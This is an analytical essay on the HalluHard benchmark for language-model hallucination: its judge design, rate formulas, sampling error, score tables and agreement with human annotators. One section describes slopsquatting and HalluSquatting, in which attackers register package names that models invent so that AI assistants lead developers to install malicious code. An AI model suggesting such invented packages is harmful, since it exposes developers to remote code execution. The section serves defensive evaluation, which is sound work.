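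Function-call errors are the most common type in HalluHard's coding results. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because function names appear all over the web, while details of how functions behave appear mostly in full documentation. The judge prompt's wider wording for function errors may account for part of the difference, since it gives the judge more ways to find one. The prompt refers to a separate system prompt that may narrow this wording, but the appendix does not include it.

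For each type, the judge answers true or false and gives a short reason with evidence or links. Unlike the judge for cited claims, it cannot answer "N/A", so it must choose true or false even if it finds no documentation for an obscure Elixir library.

### One error fails the whole answer

If an answer contains an error of any type, the whole answer counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate for coding is

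*H* = (number of hallucinated answers) / (number of all answers).

The team judged all 200 coding conversations, which gives 600 answers per target model.

To save searches, the judge stops checking for a type of error once it finds one, then moves on to the next type. If the first of five imports is invented, it skips the other four. This cannot change the verdict, because one error is enough to decide it. However, the results don't include a count of errors, so an answer with one wrong argument looks the same as an answer with ten. Stopping at the first error of any type would save more searches, but the results would lose the breakdown by type.

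Longer answers are more likely to fail. If an answer contains *n* calls, and each is invented with probability *p* independently of the others, the probability that the answer fails is

*P*(fail) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an answer contains 20 calls and each has a 2 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, so the judge should flag about 33 percent of such answers. It should flag about 10 percent of answers with five calls and 55 percent of those with 40, although the model is equally accurate per call. A target model that writes a short script therefore has an advantage over one that adds error handling, tests and a second example. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the effect of length.

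In the other three domains, the judge checks at most five claims per answer and counts each one separately, so an answer does not fail more often merely because it is longer. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated in 29.0 percent of its coding answers and 29.6 percent of its checked claims on research questions, so comparing the two rates directly can be misleading. If a research answer had failed whenever at least one of five claims was bad, and the errors were independent, the research rate would have been 1 − 0.704⁵, or about 83 percent. HalluHard's average over the four domains still combines both kinds of rate.

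Models can rank differently depending on whether invented packages are counted per package named or per answer. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and counted the invented packages in their answers. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named, 5.0 percent, but the lowest rate per answer, 2.2 percent. This was mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 32 percent of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Refusals probably improve a model's HalluHard coding score in the same way.

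### Why invented packages are dangerous

Some of HalluHard's coding questions are designed to lead a model to invent packages, following Krishna and colleagues' *Importing Phantoms*. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which computers in a cluster use to pass updates to one another.

Most coding hallucinations cause errors when the code runs. A call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, for example, stops the program. An invented package is more dangerous because an attacker can publish a real package under its name. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, let anyone with an email address publish under an unused name, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models many programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and register those names with malicious code. When a model later suggests one of these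 packages to a developer, the install command works and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of one experiment costs about $1,160.

The attack also works on AI assistants. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used invented names to run their own code on another person's machine through popular assistants (remote code execution).

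Real attacks of this kind still seem to be uncommon. Of 2,282 names invented by the models in Churilov's study, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, while researchers or defenders may have registered others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so some fake packages could reach users of several companies' models.

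HalluHard gives an invented package and an invented argument the same weight. Its coding rate therefore measures how often answers contain anything invented, which is a poor guide to how often they expose a user to attack.

The rate also doesn't describe ordinary programming. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small Llama model with a system that flags suspicious packages and lets the model try again. After the retry, between 0 and 10 percent of routine prompts still produced a flagged package, compared with between 40 and 73 percent of prompts designed to elicit invented packages. HalluHard's requests for five libraries are probably closer to the second group.

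### Looking names up in a registry

A simpler way to check for invented packages is to look them up in the package registry. PyPI returns status code 200 if a package exists and 404 if it does not. The lookup takes little compute and doesn't depend on a language model's knowledge.

The name in an import statement often differs from the name in the registry. Python programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`, so a simple lookup would mark correct code as hallucinated. Earlier versions of Churilov's study made this mistake and relied on old lists of packages. The corrected version checks each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The correction lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mentions of invented packages fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the mentions removed were import names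 of real packages.

A model can also recommend a real package that is wrong for the task. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model recommending `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The command works, but it installs an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Because `tabula` exists, the command passes a registry lookup and doesn't count as a hallucination under HalluHard's main definition. Following its prompt, the judge would probably still fail the command as an incorrect installation instruction.

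Raj and Sahu try to catch such cases with a second check, a classifier that uses details such as how many maintainers a package has. Their system raised 179 flags, often several for the same name, and half of them were for packages already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, but some of the flags are probably mistakes. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the flags, and `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, a widely used image library. Their system has a list of such import names but checks it only when PyPI has no package with the same name.

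If somebody registers an invented package name after the model suggests it, a later check will find a real package. Churilov therefore compares the date of each package with the date of the answer. HalluHard's prompt has no such rule, but this would rarely change a verdict, since about 1 percent of invented names were registered in six months.

The greatest weakness of registry lookups for HalluHard is that they check only whether a package exists. NumPy is in the registry, so `from numpy import dataframe` would pass, and so would any invented function from a real library. A language model judge that can read documentation can catch these errors. The two methods could work together, with registry lookups checking package names and the judge checking everything else.

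### Running the code

Running the program is another way to find invented functions. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a benchmark in *DELULU*. For each gap in a piece of real code, they paired the correct text with a version in which a language model had changed one element. They ran both versions in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary software, and kept the pair only if the correct version ran cleanly and the altered one failed with the expected error.

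In Python, calling an invented function such as `pandas.read_jsonl` causes an AttributeError, passing an argument that a function doesn't accept causes a TypeError, and a failed import causes an ImportError. These errors determine the verdict, so no judge has to interpret the documentation.

Checking code by running it is difficult because most code cannot run alone. Only about 5 percent of the files that Erfanian and colleagues collected could work without other files from the same project. Of those, about three quarters passed the test, even after a language model had repaired the environment up to three times. Many HalluHard answers would be even harder to run because they contain fragments, or need a cluster of machines or a database. Python reports an invented call only if it executes that line, so a call inside an error handler can go unnoticed. A false explanation of what a function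 does causes no error, so running the code would not reveal it.

### How accurate the coding judge is

*HalluHard* reports no human validation of the coding judge. Its comparisons with human annotators cover research questions and legal cases, where the judge works with extracted claims and selected passages. Those results do not carry over to the coding judge, which reads a whole program.

The closest evidence comes from Erfanian and colleagues, who also asked eight language models to review their code without running it. A model got a pair right only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the altered one. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 92.1 percent of pairs right. GPT-5.4-mini got 74.8 percent. It accepted about 15 percent of the altered versions and rejected about 11 percent of the correct ones. Most of the models had the most trouble with invented imports. HalluHard's GPT-5-mini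 was not among the eight, and it can search the web, which should help most with imports. The test was also unusually hard, because the team had selected examples that other models had gotten wrong.

When the judge grades whole answers, false alarms become more likely as the number of calls grows, just as real errors do. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of valid calls, and these mistakes are independent, it will fail about 18 percent of answers with 20 valid calls. Missed errors matter less when an answer contains several, since the judge only has to catch one. An imperfect judge could therefore overstate the hallucination rate, especially for models that write a lot of code.

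The judge's knowledge may also affect the comparison between programming languages. Python had the lowest hallucination rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 model configurations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for example, had a rate of 22.7 percent in Python and 44.0 percent in Elixir. Fan and colleagues suggest this as further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche subjects. But GPT-5-mini's knowledge of Elixir is probably weaker too, and its searches will find fewer pages about Elixir libraries, so some of the gap could come from valid Elixir code that the judge wrongly marked as hallucinated. Running the code from a sample of self-contained answers in each language would help separate the two explanations.

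## From verdicts to a hallucination rate

HalluHard turns the judge's verdicts into one percentage for each model in each domain. For legal, research and medical questions, *HalluHard* defines the hallucination rate as

*H* = (number of hallucinated claims) / (number of extracted and verifiable claims).

For coding, the rate is the share of whole answers that fail. The judge must give each answer a verdict of true or false. In the other three domains, the judge can also answer "N/A" for a claim, so the rate depends partly on how those claims are counted.

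### Abstentions and unreachable pages

Abstentions and claims whose sources the judge cannot open do not count as hallucinations, but they may still count toward the total number of claims, which lowers the hallucination rate. Suppose the judge receives 100 claims, of which 30 are hallucinated, 10 are abstentions and 10 cite pages it cannot open. If all 100 count toward the total, the rate is 30 percent. Excluding the claims that cite unreachable pages raises it to 30/90, or about 33 percent, and excluding the abstentions as well raises it to 30/80, or 37.5 percent.

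The published description doesn't settle whether claims with unreachable sources count toward the hallucination rate. The word "verifiable" in the formula suggests that they are excluded. The paper also describes a "verification error flag" in the judge's output, which marks technical failures and would let the software remove them. However, the judge's instructions for legal claims require exactly five fields, and this flag is not one of them. The paper also uses "verifiable" for the claims that the extractor looks for, which only need a citation and a statement. In that sense, a claim with a dead link would still count.

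Under either reading, the hallucination rate is too low if the judge excuses claims that cite invented web addresses, which usually return a 404 error. Suppose 30 of 100 claims should fail, but the judge excuses 10 of them that cite made-up links. The rate should be 30 percent, but it is 20 percent if the excused claims stay in the denominator and 22 percent if they are dropped.

The loophole probably has little effect, because models without search mostly cite rulings, books and articles by name, and models with search have real addresses to copy. But Fan and colleagues do not report how many claims ended in "N/A" for any model, so nobody can calculate from the published results how much the rule changed the scores.

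The effect could have been especially large for Gemini with search, which HalluHard left out because the judge could not open its links. If HalluHard had included it, most of its linked claims might have ended in "N/A". Its rate would then have been misleadingly low or based on only the few remaining claims.

Abstentions also affect the rate. The extractor should skip them, so most never reach the judge, and a model that declines to discuss an obscure case supplies fewer claims. A model can therefore score low on the main benchmark because it attempts less, not only because it knows more. The main results do not include an abstention rate, but the team measured one in a side experiment with 350 short questions. There, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially about obscure but real items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Models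 also abstained far more often on these short questions than in the long answers.

### Five claims from each answer

To limit costs, HalluHard samples only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each domain with citations. With three answers per conversation and up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, this gives at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model and domain.

A sample of five claims can leave out most of the claims in an answer. The 10 research answers used to test the extractor contained 128 claims, or about 13 each, so sampling five from each would cover 39 percent of them. The five-claim limit gives every answer with at least five claims the same weight. Without it, an answer with 30 citations would count six times as much as an answer with five.

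A model can raise its accuracy by saying less, so benchmarks that split answers into claims usually also report recall, which measures how much of the relevant information an answer covers. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims per answer partly addresses this problem and keeps models comparable.

The sample removes the effect of the number of claims, but it does not give a model credit for covering more. If one model makes five safe statements and another makes the same five plus ten riskier ones, the second will usually have the higher hallucination rate, even though its answer includes everything in the first.

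The hallucination rate does not show how many claims passed. In the legal results for Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (46.2 percent of 1,184 claims failed) and high effort (44.8 percent of 1,454). But about 640 claims passed at low effort and about 800 at high effort, so a lawyer would have received roughly a quarter more usable claims at high effort.

Claims in the sample also share references. GPT-5.2 without reasoning cited 647 different references for its 1,267 legal claims, or about two claims per reference. Opus 4.5 at high effort cited 1,073 for 1,454 claims, or about 1.4 per reference. The judge evaluates each claim separately, so one invented ruling cited for three points can count as three hallucinated claims.

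### How precise the rates are

A rate based on a sample differs somewhat from the rate that the team would get by judging everything. For *n* independent claims with a hallucination rate *p*, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a rate of 30 percent and 1,500 claims, this is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,500) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

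But claims from the same conversation are not independent. They share a subject, a history and sometimes a source, so they tend to pass or fail together. If each conversation supplies *m* claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The paper gives no figure for the correlation. If we assume it is 0.2, the factor for 15 claims per conversation would be √3.8 ≈ 1.95. The standard error would rise to about 2.3 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval around a measured rate of 30 percent would run from about 25.5 to 34.5. Two models with rates near 30 percent in the same domain would have to differ by about 6.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A somewhat smaller gap would be enough if both models answered the same questions, because hard questions would then raise both rates.

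A side experiment in *HalluHard*, which ran the open-weight model GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, provides a rough check on these estimates. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. GLM-4.7's average hallucination rate over the four domains stayed between 77.1 and 77.5 percent. Its legal rates were 67.7, 64.6 and 69.4 percent, which is about as much variation as the larger standard error predicts. Its research rates stayed between 90.7 and 92.1 percent, which fits the smaller standard error. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that a gap of two or three points between models in the legal domain means little.

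The average over four domains is more precise, since errors in one domain partly cancel errors in another. With the same assumed correlation, its standard error at 30 percent is about 1.1 points. None of these figures accounts for the judge's mistakes, which a larger sample would not remove.

### The scores from late 2025

The table gives the hallucination rates of all 17 configurations in *HalluHard* in percent, from lowest to highest average.

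| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
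| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
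| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 80.1 | 61.8 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

Larger and newer models from the same company tend to hallucinate less. The average hallucination rate falls from 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano to 75.9 for GPT-5-mini, 71.8 for GPT-5 and 58.8 for GPT-5.2. It also falls from Claude Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. The gaps between the four models from DeepSeek-Chat to GLM-4.7 are too small to rank them.

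Every configuration without search had a much lower hallucination rate on legal questions than on research or medical questions. HalluHard does not explain why. Many of the legal questions are standard exam material, and many web pages discuss the landmark cases that answer them, so models have probably seen those citations often.

Search considerably reduced the research and medical hallucination rates. For Opus 4.5, the research rate fell from 84.0 to 29.6 percent and the medical rate from 85.6 to 29.2 percent. Search made less difference to the legal and coding rates. The legal rate for GPT-5.2-thinking and the coding rate for Opus 4.5 were slightly higher with search, though both increases could be due to chance. But search reduced the coding rate for GPT-5.2-thinking from 32.2 to 15.8 percent.

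Only two of the models have scores both with and without search. GPT-5.2-thinking does better without search, and Opus 4.5 does better with it. The scores with search are the relevant ones for choosing a model that will search the web. The scores without search indicate how far to trust a model's citations when it has no sources to consult, as in an application that calls the model without a search tool.

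The models also ran at their default reasoning effort, which is medium for GPT-5.2-thinking and high for Opus 4.5. This affects the comparison in law, where HalluHard tested several levels. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law was 46.4 percent without reasoning, 28.8 percent at low effort, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. The rate at high effort is the lowest in the paper for law, lower than that of Opus 4.5 with search, but it doesn't appear in the main results. Turning reasoning on clearly helped GPT-5.2 in law. The differences between effort levels are harder to interpret, since low and medium differ by less than five points. For Opus 4.5, the rates at all three levels were within 1.5 points of each other.

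Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning does not reliably help because it produces longer, more detailed answers, which carry more risk. But length alone cannot raise the hallucination rate, because the formula divides by the number of claims and the team judged at most five per answer. More detailed answers would raise the rate only if the added claims concerned more obscure points or each claim contained more assertions that could fail.

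### What "30 percent" means

The best-known result, 30.2 percent for Opus 4.5 with search, is the plain mean of its four domain rates:

(33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) / 4 = 30.2.

Each domain has the same weight in the average, although a model can receive up to 1,500 verdicts in each domain with citations and 600 in coding. Weighting every verdict equally would barely change the average for Opus 4.5 with search, to 30.4 percent. It would raise the average for GPT-5.2-thinking with search from 38.2 to 42.2 percent, because coding, that model's best domain, would count for less.

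Averaging can also hide large differences between domains. Opus 4.5 without search averages 60.0 percent, though no domain has a rate near that. It averages 71.5 percent over the three domains with citations, and its coding rate is 25.7 percent.

The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 with search "still hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases", and the paper uses almost the same wording. In three of the four domains, the figure refers to single claims with citations, though "cases" could suggest answers or conversations. The share of answers with at least one bad claim is usually higher. If every answer contributes five claims and 30 percent of all claims fail, the failures could make up every claim in 30 percent of the answers, or they could be spread so evenly that every answer has one or two. The share of answers with at least one bad claim could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent.

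Most of the failed research claims of Opus 4.5 with search cite a real source that does not support them, so the figure does not mean that 30 percent of the model's sources were invented. HalluHard also favours obscure subjects and calls for a citation after every factual sentence, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the same model errs when someone asks for a recipe or a summary of a well-known book.

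The paper and the project's website both give "~30%" as the rate for the strongest configurations, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search. This is accurate for Opus 4.5, but the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking with search is eight points higher, a gap several times larger than the likely sampling error.

### Invented sources and unsupported statements

For research questions, *HalluHard* also reports how often each test failed. Without search, 38.6 percent of Opus 4.5's references and 83.9 percent of its content tests failed. These figures overlap because the judge must fail the content of any claim whose reference has failed, which makes unsupported content look like a larger share of the failures than it is.

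Subtraction separates the two kinds of failure. Every claim with a failed reference counts as a hallucination, so the hallucinated claims that remain are those whose source is real but does not support the statement:

(real source, unsupported content) = (hallucination rate) − (reference failure rate).

For Opus 4.5 without search, this is 84.0 − 38.6 = 45.4 percent. The table gives the results for all four configurations. Fan and colleagues do not report the figures in its last three columns, which are calculated from their published rates.

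| Model | Reference failed | Real source, unsupported content | Not hallucinated | Unsupported share of claims with a real source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% | 24% |

Without search, the two kinds of failure are closer in size than they appear from the published rates, especially for Opus 4.5. Some reference failures are also minor, such as a wrong page number.

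Search nearly eliminated reference failures for both models. It also improved the match between statement and source, though far less for GPT-5.2-thinking than for Opus 4.5. Among claims with a real source, the share without support fell from 66 to 49 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74 to 24 percent for Opus 4.5. As a share of all GPT-5.2-thinking's claims, those with a real source but unsupported content barely changed, from 47.2 to 46.2 percent. This is because search also raised the share of its references that passed from 71.9 to 93.6 percent, so more claims had a real source and could fail in this way.

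The last column assumes that every claim without a failed reference had a real source. If some of these claims had unreachable sources and stayed in the denominator, the true percentages would be a little higher.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent with the judge's instructions, under which the content failure rate should equal the overall hallucination rate. For GPT-5.2-thinking without search, the content failure rate is 73.8 percent and the hallucination rate is 75.3 percent, so the judge apparently failed the reference without failing the content in about 1.5 percent of claims. For Opus 4.5, the difference is only 0.1 points. The subtraction does not depend on this rule, so the derived figures still hold.

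Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining content failures to PDFs that the target models could not open. This would explain why GPT-5.2-thinking, which retrieved more research papers than Claude, cited so many real sources that did not support its claims. The paper reports the split only for research questions, so it is unclear whether legal and medical answers follow the same pattern.

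### What happens over three turns

The published rates are averages over the three turns of a conversation. Models hallucinate more in later turns in the domains with citations, but less in coding. Someone who asks only one legal question would therefore get a somewhat lower hallucination rate than the table shows. The same models would probably have had higher rates in a benchmark with five turns.

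Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, in which the target model builds on its own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of research conversations reappeared later.

| Model | Incorrect references | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
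| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Models do repeat citations from earlier turns, and each repetition counts again. If a model invents an article in the first turn and cites it once in each of two later turns, the judge can record three hallucinated claims for one invented article. In a conversation with 15 judged claims, those three make up 20 percent.

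Over all conversations, though, the direct effect is modest. The second and third turns together supply at most 1,000 judged claims per domain. If each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references led to one hallucinated claim among those 1,000, the rate for the later turns would rise by 3.4 percentage points. For Opus 4.5, it would rise by one point. These increases would double if every reference came back in both turns, and shrink if the random sample missed some of the repeated references.

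The models that make the most mistakes don't repeat the most mistakes either. DeepSeek-Reasoner had 433 incorrect references and repeated 16 of them, while GPT-5.2 had 166 and repeated 34. GPT-5.2 may refer back to its earlier sources more often, whether they are right or wrong. Testing this would require knowing how often models repeat correct references, which the paper doesn't report.

The paper does not specify which claims the counts cover. If they cover only the judged sample, which contains at most 500 claims from the first turn, then the 256 errors for Opus 4.5 mean that at least 51 percent of its first-turn references were wrong. Its reference failure rate over all three turns was 38.6 percent, so its references would have become more accurate after the first turn. That is the opposite of what self-conditioning predicts, and the rise in hallucinations would have to come from unsupported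 content. If the counts instead cover every claim in the first answers, perhaps 1,300 at about 13 per answer, the 256 errors amount to about 20 percent, which fits a rise in later turns.

Self-conditioning can also happen without exact repetition. A model that misdescribes a theory in its first answer may look for new sources to support the same mistake. The counts don't include such cases, so they may understate the effect.

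However, a simpler explanation is that the follow-up questions are harder, because the user model has to make them specific. A conversation may begin with the general rule on hearsay and arrive two questions later at an unusual exception in one state. That question is harder even for a model that has made no mistakes so far. The first answer may also have cited the best-known sources already, so the next one needs more obscure ones.

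Two tests could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the target model the third question in a new conversation, adding only the background needed to understand it. If the hallucination rate stayed high, the question would be the cause. They could also correct the errors in the first answer before continuing the conversation. If the rate in later turns fell, the model's earlier errors would be at least partly responsible.

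The coding results suggest that the content of the questions matters a good deal. In coding conversations, the target model also receives its own earlier mistakes, yet its hallucination rate falls. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations start with a broad task and then narrow to tasks such as fixing one function, which give the model less opportunity to invent things. This is plausible, but it also means that self-conditioning is either weak in coding or smaller than the effect of easier questions.

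The scoring method may account for part of the fall, since an answer that repairs a single function contains fewer calls that could make it fail. The seed questions are also unusually risky. For example, a model is more likely to make up names when asked for five obscure libraries than when asked a follow-up about one of them. Counting errors per function call or per package in each turn would show whether the models really become more accurate.

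### Comparing scores from different dates

The project's website presents HalluHard as a leaderboard, which encourages readers to compare new models with those of late 2025. This is fair only if the benchmark has stayed the same. New seed questions could be easier or harder, a different user model might write gentler follow-ups, and a more capable judge could accept correct claims that GPT-5-mini had rejected.

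The software entry for *HalluHard* lists separate scripts for generating and judging answers, which makes some of these changes easy to check. Anyone who has kept the old answers can run a new judge on them and see how much the scores move, without running the old models again. A new set of questions takes more work, because an older model has to answer them too. If Opus 4.5 with search had a hallucination rate of 30 percent on the old questions and 24 percent on the new ones, a later model's 24 percent on the new ones would be no improvement over Opus 4.5.

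Newer models may also have trained on more of the underlying papers and guidelines, and on discussions of the benchmark's own questions. Memorising the questions would help less than on a test with an answer key, because HalluHard has none and its follow-up questions change with each conversation. It could still lower the hallucination rate in the first turn, where every model receives the same prepared question.

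## How far the judge agrees with people

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on research questions and on legal cases. For the research questions, the two postgraduate students whose lists of claims served to test the extractor also independently judged the claims in the same 10 answers. The work covered more than 120 claims and took about 10 hours because the students had to understand the cited papers first. The team then compared three automatic judges with the students: HalluHard's own, an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, which reads only search snippets. *HalluHard* reports these levels of agreement:

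| Comparison | References | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web-search judge with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The content column matters more for the hallucination rate, because a claim with a failed reference automatically fails the content test. HalluHard's judge did best of the three on content. It agreed with people about 88 percent of the time, and Fan and colleagues conclude from this that it is reliable.

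### A lead of three or four claims

HalluHard's judge agrees with people on content three percentage points more often than OpenAI's does, which would be about four claims out of 120. The real gap may be only three claims. If the sample had 107 claims, the two students agreed on 100 of the references and 99 of the content verdicts, and the team scored the judges only on those, the results would match the percentages in the table to within a tenth of a point. HalluHard's judge would then have matched the students on 87 of the 99 content verdicts, OpenAI's on 84 and SAFE on 81. The paper does not give these counts, but it describes the human verdicts as "consensus labels", which fits this reading.

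The three-claim lead of HalluHard's judge over OpenAI's could easily be luck. OpenAI's judge agreed with the students about Carol Dweck's book and HalluHard's did not, so HalluHard's must have agreed with them on at least four claims where OpenAI's did not. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5 percent of the time. The six-claim lead over SAFE is less likely to be luck, but it isn't conclusive either. If the split was eight to two, for instance, the figure would be 11 percent.

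The agreement rate is also imprecise. For 87 matches out of 99, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 80 to 93 percent if the claims are independent. But these claims came from only 10 answers, and claims in one answer share a subject and often a source, so the true interval is wider. The team selected the answers but does not explain how it did so or name the models that wrote them.

If the team did leave out the disputed claims, the table also makes the judge look closer to human performance than it was. The students' 92.5 percent covers all 107 claims, while the judge's 87.9 percent covers only the 99 on which the students agreed. On each of the eight disputed claims, a yes-or-no verdict has to match exactly one of the two students. Counting those claims as half a match each, the judge's average agreement with a single student is

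(87 + 4) / 107 = 85.0 percent.

The gap between the judge and a second human annotator is then 7.5 points instead of 4.6.

### Agreement by chance

Two annotators can agree often without much skill if nearly all the claims deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept their usual share of rejections but assigned them at random:

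κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The paper doesn't report what share of the claims the students or the judge rejected, so any estimate of kappa for this study depends heavily on the share we assume. If each rejected 80 percent, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of claims, and agreement of 87.9 percent would give a kappa of about 0.62.

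| Assumed share of claims that both sides reject | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 87.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.33 |

The last row is a realistic possibility, since 13 of the 17 model configurations had hallucination rates of 84 percent or more on research questions. If the students rejected 90 percent of the claims in the sample, a program that rejected every claim would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time, more often than HalluHard's judge did.

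Raw agreement is therefore a poor basis for comparing studies. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had two people choose the better of two model answers or call a tie. The two people agreed on only 66.5 percent of 400 items, but their kappa was 0.48, higher than the value in the last row of the table, because their choices were more evenly spread and chance agreement was only about 35 percent.

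When almost every claim falls into one category, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. It would be more useful to know how many claims the judge and the people both accepted, how many they both rejected, and how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed errors.

### One hundred legal verdicts

For the legal cases, the team drew 100 claims at random from those the judge had already decided. A single annotator with internet access checked each verdict and agreed with 94 percent of the reference verdicts and 86 percent of the content verdicts. With 100 independent claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for the content figure is about 78 to 91 percent.

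The judge and the annotator agreed on content slightly less often for legal questions than for research questions, but their agreement beyond chance may be higher. The 17 configurations had an average legal hallucination rate of 53 percent. If the sample had a similar rate, and the annotator rejected about as many claims as the judge, chance agreement would be about 50 percent and kappa about 0.72, compared with 0.62 for research questions under the 80 percent assumption.

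The design of the legal study probably raised agreement, though. The students had judged the research claims for themselves, but the legal annotator was asked to agree or disagree with the judge's verdict. People who see an answer before they form their own view tend to move towards it, an effect called anchoring. It should be strongest for borderline claims, where either verdict is defensible. The annotator did overrule the judge on both the *Chapa* citation and the "Fish-Fri" ruling after consulting the sources. Because the study had only one annotator, there is also no way to tell how often a second would have disagreed with the first.

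Under the dependency rule, the six disagreements about references may have caused up to six of the 14 disagreements about content. Better searches or a looser rule on page numbers would correct those, but the judge would have to read better to correct the other eight or more.

*HalluHard* reports no human check of medical or coding verdicts, so two of the four domains in the headline average have no validation. The medical gap is serious because medical hallucination rates without search were among the highest in the benchmark. Medical guidelines are often long, with separate recommendations for different groups of patients. A judge given about 1,500 words could miss the passage that supports a claim, or accept as support a recommendation written for a different group. The results for research papers and court rulings don't show how often either error happens.

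### People disagree too

The disagreements that Fan and colleagues examined had similar causes in both domains. On references, the judge was usually too strict or its searches found too little. On content, the main issue was how closely a claim's wording had to match its source.

The same issue explains most of the claims that HalluHard's judge got right and OpenAI's got wrong, which weakens the comparison between them. If the two judges differ mainly in how much paraphrase they allow, the better score goes to the one whose standard is closer to that of the two students who annotated the claims. Two annotators with a stricter or looser standard might have put OpenAI's judge ahead.

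Fan and colleagues argue that these disagreements reflect the difficulty of the task, since people also disagree about the same borderline cases. This is a fair point, because no judge can fully agree with people who disagree with each other. The two students also differed over how much paraphrase to allow.

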